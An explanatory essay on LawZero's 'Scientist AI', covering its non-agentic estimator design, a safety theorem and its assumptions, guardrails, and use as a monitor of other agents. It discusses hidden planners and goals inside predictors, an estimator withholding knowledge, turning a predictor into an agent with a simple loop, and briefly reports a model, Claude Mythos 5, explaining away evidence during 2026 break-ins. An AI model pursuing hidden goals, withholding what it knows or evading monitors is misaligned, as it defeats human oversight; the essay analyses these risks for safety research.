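Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build a system of this kind. The nonprofit started with $40 million from philanthropic donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview, describes the aim as a highly intelligent system with limited affordances and very little goal-directedness.

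The design starts with the training data. People write for their own purposes, and much of what they write is false. If someone flooded the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat", a language model trained on it would tend to repeat the claim, and each additional copy would make the error harder to correct. LawZero addresses this with contextualisation, which rewrites each claim as a record of who made it, where and when. For example, a record might say that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The record would be true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven results enter the data as plain facts.

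By Bayes' rule, a post about a flat Earth is evidence for one only if people would be more likely to write it on a flat Earth than on a round one. If believers would write the same posts in either case, a million posts leave the odds of a flat Earth unchanged. But if the system treats the posts as independent, and each as 0.001 per cent more likely on a flat Earth, a million of them multiply those odds by about 22,000. Contextualisation therefore works only if the system also learns why people say what they say, including how often they copy one another.

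The system has two parts. An estimator takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a 5 per cent chance of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. A generator proposes hypotheses that might help to answer a question, and the estimator assigns each one a probability. Suppose someone asks whether a website move will succeed, and the generator suggests that the new disk may be too small. The estimator might give this a 10 per cent chance, and give the move a 20 per cent chance of success if the disk is too small and a 95 per cent chance if it is not. The overall chance of success is then 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 95 = 87.5 per cent.

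When the data record that someone made a claim, the generator must include among the possible explanations that the claim is true. If a doctor wrote that a drug works, one explanation is that it does work, and the estimator has to give this a probability. Users can then get the system's own estimate of whether the drug works, instead of a prediction of what doctors would say. LawZero doesn't require the generator to be honest, because the estimator decides how likely each hypothesis is. But a generator could still mislead by omission. If it never mentioned the disk, the estimator might fail to account for the problem and give a probability of 95 per cent.

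The central safety requirement is consequence invariance: the effects of the system's predictions must never influence its training. LawZero illustrates the danger with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose at the World Cup and then plays badly to make the forecast come true. To prevent this, developers score the estimator only against a fixed set of data. They may not reward it for the effects of its answers, or even choose between two versions by how well each performed after release. Events after release can enter the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary records. A company could find this rule hard to keep. If it replaced a version because customers disliked the forecasts, the effects of that version's answers would have helped to select its successor.

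Estimators must also predict their own influence, since people may act on what they hear. In the earlier bank example, announcing either a 99 or a 10 per cent chance of failure would prove accurate. The Scientist AI would handle this with counterfactual questions such as "if you were to announce q, how likely would the bank be to fail?" The estimator treats each possible announcement as imposed from outside, like the "do" in causal notation. Separate code then finds the announcements that would prove accurate and chooses among them by a fixed rule, such as preferring the one with the least predicted harm, which here would be 10 per cent. The rule still favours one outcome over another, but people can inspect it in the code. Fornasiere and colleagues concede that answering these counterfactual questions accurately remains an open problem.

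Before releasing any answer, the surrounding code also uses the estimator to calculate how likely a specified harm would be with and without the release. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The estimator puts the chance that it would work at 55 per cent, and the chance that saying so would cause harm at 30 per cent. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1 per cent, releasing the answer would raise the odds of harm from 1:99 to 3:7, or about 42-fold, so the system would withhold it. This guardrail assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which may be false in a hospital.

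### The safety proof and its assumptions

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, make the formal case that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous estimator by accident. Their ideal is the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities a perfect reasoner would reach from the initial assumptions and the data. The training loss measures how far an estimator is from this ideal. An estimator counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen factor, compared with never answering anything. The main theorem is

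P(training produces a dangerous estimator) ≤ C × R.

Among the estimators that random initialisation could produce, R is the largest dangerous share in any group with nearly equal loss. C is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share of any group. After training, the dangerous share of each group is at most C × R, so the average over all the groups is too. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the risk is at most one in a million. But if R is one in 1,000 and C is the same, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. The safety case therefore depends on R and C being small, which the theorem doesn't show.

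| Assumption | Reason to accept it | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous estimators are rare among those with similar loss | Serious harm would require many coordinated errors | One bias produces all the errors at once |
| Training does not favour dangerous estimators | Nothing in the training rewards an estimator for its effects on the world | Something that training does favour happens to go with danger |
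| The initial assumptions and data are neutral | The assumptions are broad, and the data say who made each claim | Someone chooses the data in order to steer the system |
| The estimator understands factual statements as people mean them | Each statement has to fit with paraphrases, measurements and contradictions | Its answers drift towards what people usually say |
| An ideal estimator would be safe behind the guardrail | Designers have to check this for each use | Many answers that are harmless singly add up to serious harm |

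The most important assumption is that dangerous estimators are rare. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with an estimator that monitors a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that for 100 users to be seriously harmed, the estimator would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them, and that 1 per cent of estimators with a given loss would make any particular one of these mistakes. If the mistakes were independent, the share of those estimators that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

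They say that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence the figure could be very different. The same network produces every answer, so one mistaken belief can affect all of them. If 1 per cent of estimators regarded flattery as harmless, those estimators might approve all 10,000 flattering messages, and the dangerous share would be one in 100. In the technical appendix, they concede that the rarity can collapse if harmful errors hardly affect the training loss. Counting possible errors can't show how much harmful errors affect the loss in real networks.

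Researchers also cannot calculate R or C directly. Bengio and colleagues propose training many estimators and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the assumption, but the test cannot confirm it. A simpler result holds without the assumption. An estimator becomes safe as training brings it closer to the ideal, as long as the ideal is safe. This result gives no assurance about an estimator whose training stops short of the ideal, and all training has to stop at some point.

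Even if every assumption is true, the theorem covers only hidden goals in the estimator. It leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, data that don't reveal a hazard, malicious queries, interactions among several estimators, and agents that people build on top of an estimator. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the statement released with the paper in July, says the organisation is now researching agentic extensions.

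The paper reports no experiments. It states what contextualisation must achieve but doesn't provide a finished method. It lists tests of the main assumptions as future work. According to Be Giant, as of November 2026 LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

A few lines of code could make an estimator that has no goal part of a system that pursues one. Suppose a website migration has stalled, and a program queries the estimator for the probability that the site will be running by Friday after each possible next step. The estimator returns 90 per cent if someone clears disk space, 30 per cent if someone restarts the copy, and 10 per cent if everyone waits. The program clears the disk, adds the result to its description of the situation, and queries the estimator again.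 The combined system is now pursuing the goal of getting the site running, though the estimator itself still has no preference about websites. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, works on the same principle.

LawZero doesn't deny this, but replies that the goal would then be in code that people can read and check, and that the estimator would block steps it estimated to be too dangerous. For public use, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest accepting only factual questions and refusing any about how agents would behave. For example, a user couldn't ask what an expert chemist in their position would do to make LSD.

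That restriction would stop someone from using the system to imitate an expert, but it would not stop the website program, which makes only factual queries about what would happen after each step and none about agents. The guardrail is therefore the main protection, but anyone who obtained the estimator itself could run it without the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good estimator retains enough information to predict the next word of a text, so that person could probably also recover an ordinary language model from it. The paper's authors present this as a reason to expect the system to be capable, but it is also a reason to guard the estimator carefully.

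When the interviewer Rob Wiblin brought up the demand for agents, Bengio said that earlier presentations had focused too much on predictors without goals. In the short term, Bengio wants to use the estimator to monitor other companies' existing agents.

How useful a predictor would be as the basis of an agent depends on the learning claim. If the claim is true, a system that has learned only to predict will lack some of the skill that agents get from practice. Agents built on it may be clumsy, which would probably make the estimator harder to misuse as an agent. If the claim is false, a simple loop may be enough to turn the estimator into an excellent agent. That would help LawZero compete, but it would also make the estimator more dangerous if misused.

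### Goals inside a predictor

Another objection is that prediction may itself require something like agency. To predict a strong chess player's next move, a system may have to search through moves as the player does. Gwern argues that an intelligent tool will contain its own search processes and planners, which might discover dangerous instrumental goals and act on them. Gwern became convinced that this concern was more than theoretical because GPT-3, an early language model trained only to predict text, could play the part of an agent.

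A system can search for chess moves to predict a player without preferring that either side win, and it can stop searching once it has an answer. The system would become dangerous if it also chose its answers for their effects on the world. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden planner would have to make many coordinated errors in its estimates of harm, and that training penalises such errors. The argument then depends again on whether dangerous estimators are rare.

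They also rely on the generator to expose hidden goals, because it has to state the hypotheses behind an answer in ordinary language. A false explanation should conflict with the estimator's other probabilities. But a network may use information that it never puts into words. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report what it knows "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about an earlier version of the design, Bengio argued that the system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. Withholding is less harmful than lying if the guardrail treats uncertainty as a reason to block an action, but frequent uncertainty will then block a lot of useful work too.

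Human text is another possible source of goals. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* describes training on such text as planting the seeds of unintended agency, which reinforcement learning then grows. Contextualisation makes a model less likely to imitate the people it reads about, because it learns to explain their words rather than continue them. But an accurate estimator still needs knowledge of how people persuade, deceive and protect themselves to explain what they write. Contextualisation can't remove that knowledge, but it may keep it from shaping the system's own answers.

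Facts and claims may be hard to separate consistently. LawZero's plain-language account lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among factual statements, but the technical paper treats communicated scientific theories as claims. Outside mathematics and laboratory measurements, nearly all the data will be claims, so the system will have few plain facts from which to learn how factual questions work. Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn this through practice at estimating whether claims are true, but they describe that as an assumption to test.

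### Whether it can compete

Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the approach requires only a different training objective and different processing of the data. If so, LawZero could use the same kinds of network and computer as everyone else. But the design rules out starting from an existing language model, so LawZero would have to pay for all of the training. Its system would then compete with systems that learn from practice as well as from text. In a 2026 talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio said that the ability to act may be the most significant gap between AI and human-level intelligence, apart from control of a body.

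Research is one of the main uses LawZero has in mind, and agents are already strong there. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave an autonomous agent 107 problems from recent AI papers. It improved on the best human result in 86 of them, and its average improvement across all 107 was about 25 per cent. An agent can try many ideas on problems like these because a computer can test each one. The Scientist AI would have no drive to run such tests. If two theories fitted all past observations equally well, it would average their predictions and leave people to look for an experiment that could decide between them.

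This is less of a disadvantage where experiments are slow. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking an idea takes almost no time or money, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Suppose one drug candidate in 100 works. If tests are cheap, an agent can find it by trying all 100, even if it predicts poorly. If a laboratory can afford only ten tests, it will find an average of 0.1 working drugs by choosing at random, but two if an estimator can pick out candidates that each have a 20 per cent chance of working. Zitnik expects scientists to choose which experiments to pursue, with AI reviewing the hypotheses as results come in. An honest estimator would fit that arrangement well, but Zitnik also wants the AI to learn from the results over time, which Scientist AI could do only through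 new training runs.

Monitoring agents is a more promising first market, because a monitor benefits from demand for agents instead of competing with them. The monitor would need a very low rate of false alarms. If false alarms are independent and it wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless actions, an agent that needs 500 actions will finish without interruption less than 1 per cent of the time. At 0.01 per cent, the agent will do so about 95 per cent of the time. A monitor that looks accurate on single actions might therefore still be too disruptive to sell.

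The break-ins of 2026 offer some support for separate monitors, since other copies of Claude Mythos 5 correctly judged most of the evidence that the model had explained away during its attack. A monitor without a task to finish may therefore recognize evidence that an agent dismisses. But those copies were ordinary language models, so the result supports separating the monitor from the agent more than it supports LawZero's training method.

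LawZero could show that its training adds something by training a Scientist AI and a language model with the same data and computing power. Both would then estimate the chances of events that occurred after their data ended, and these should include events in subjects where the data contain few plain facts. Researchers could also repeat the training with thousands of added texts that make a false claim, and measure which system's estimates change more. To test the systems as guardrails, they could compare how many harmful actions each catches at the same false-alarm rate, including actions by agents more capable than the system itself.

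LawZero would need a harder test to show that its estimator can compete directly with agents. It would have to put the estimator in a loop, give it long tasks such as moving websites, and compare its completion rate and cost with those of an agent trained by reinforcement learning. A good result would answer much of Gwern's economic objection. But the estimator running in a loop would be an agent, and LawZero would need a new safety case for it, because the existing proof covers only the estimator itself.
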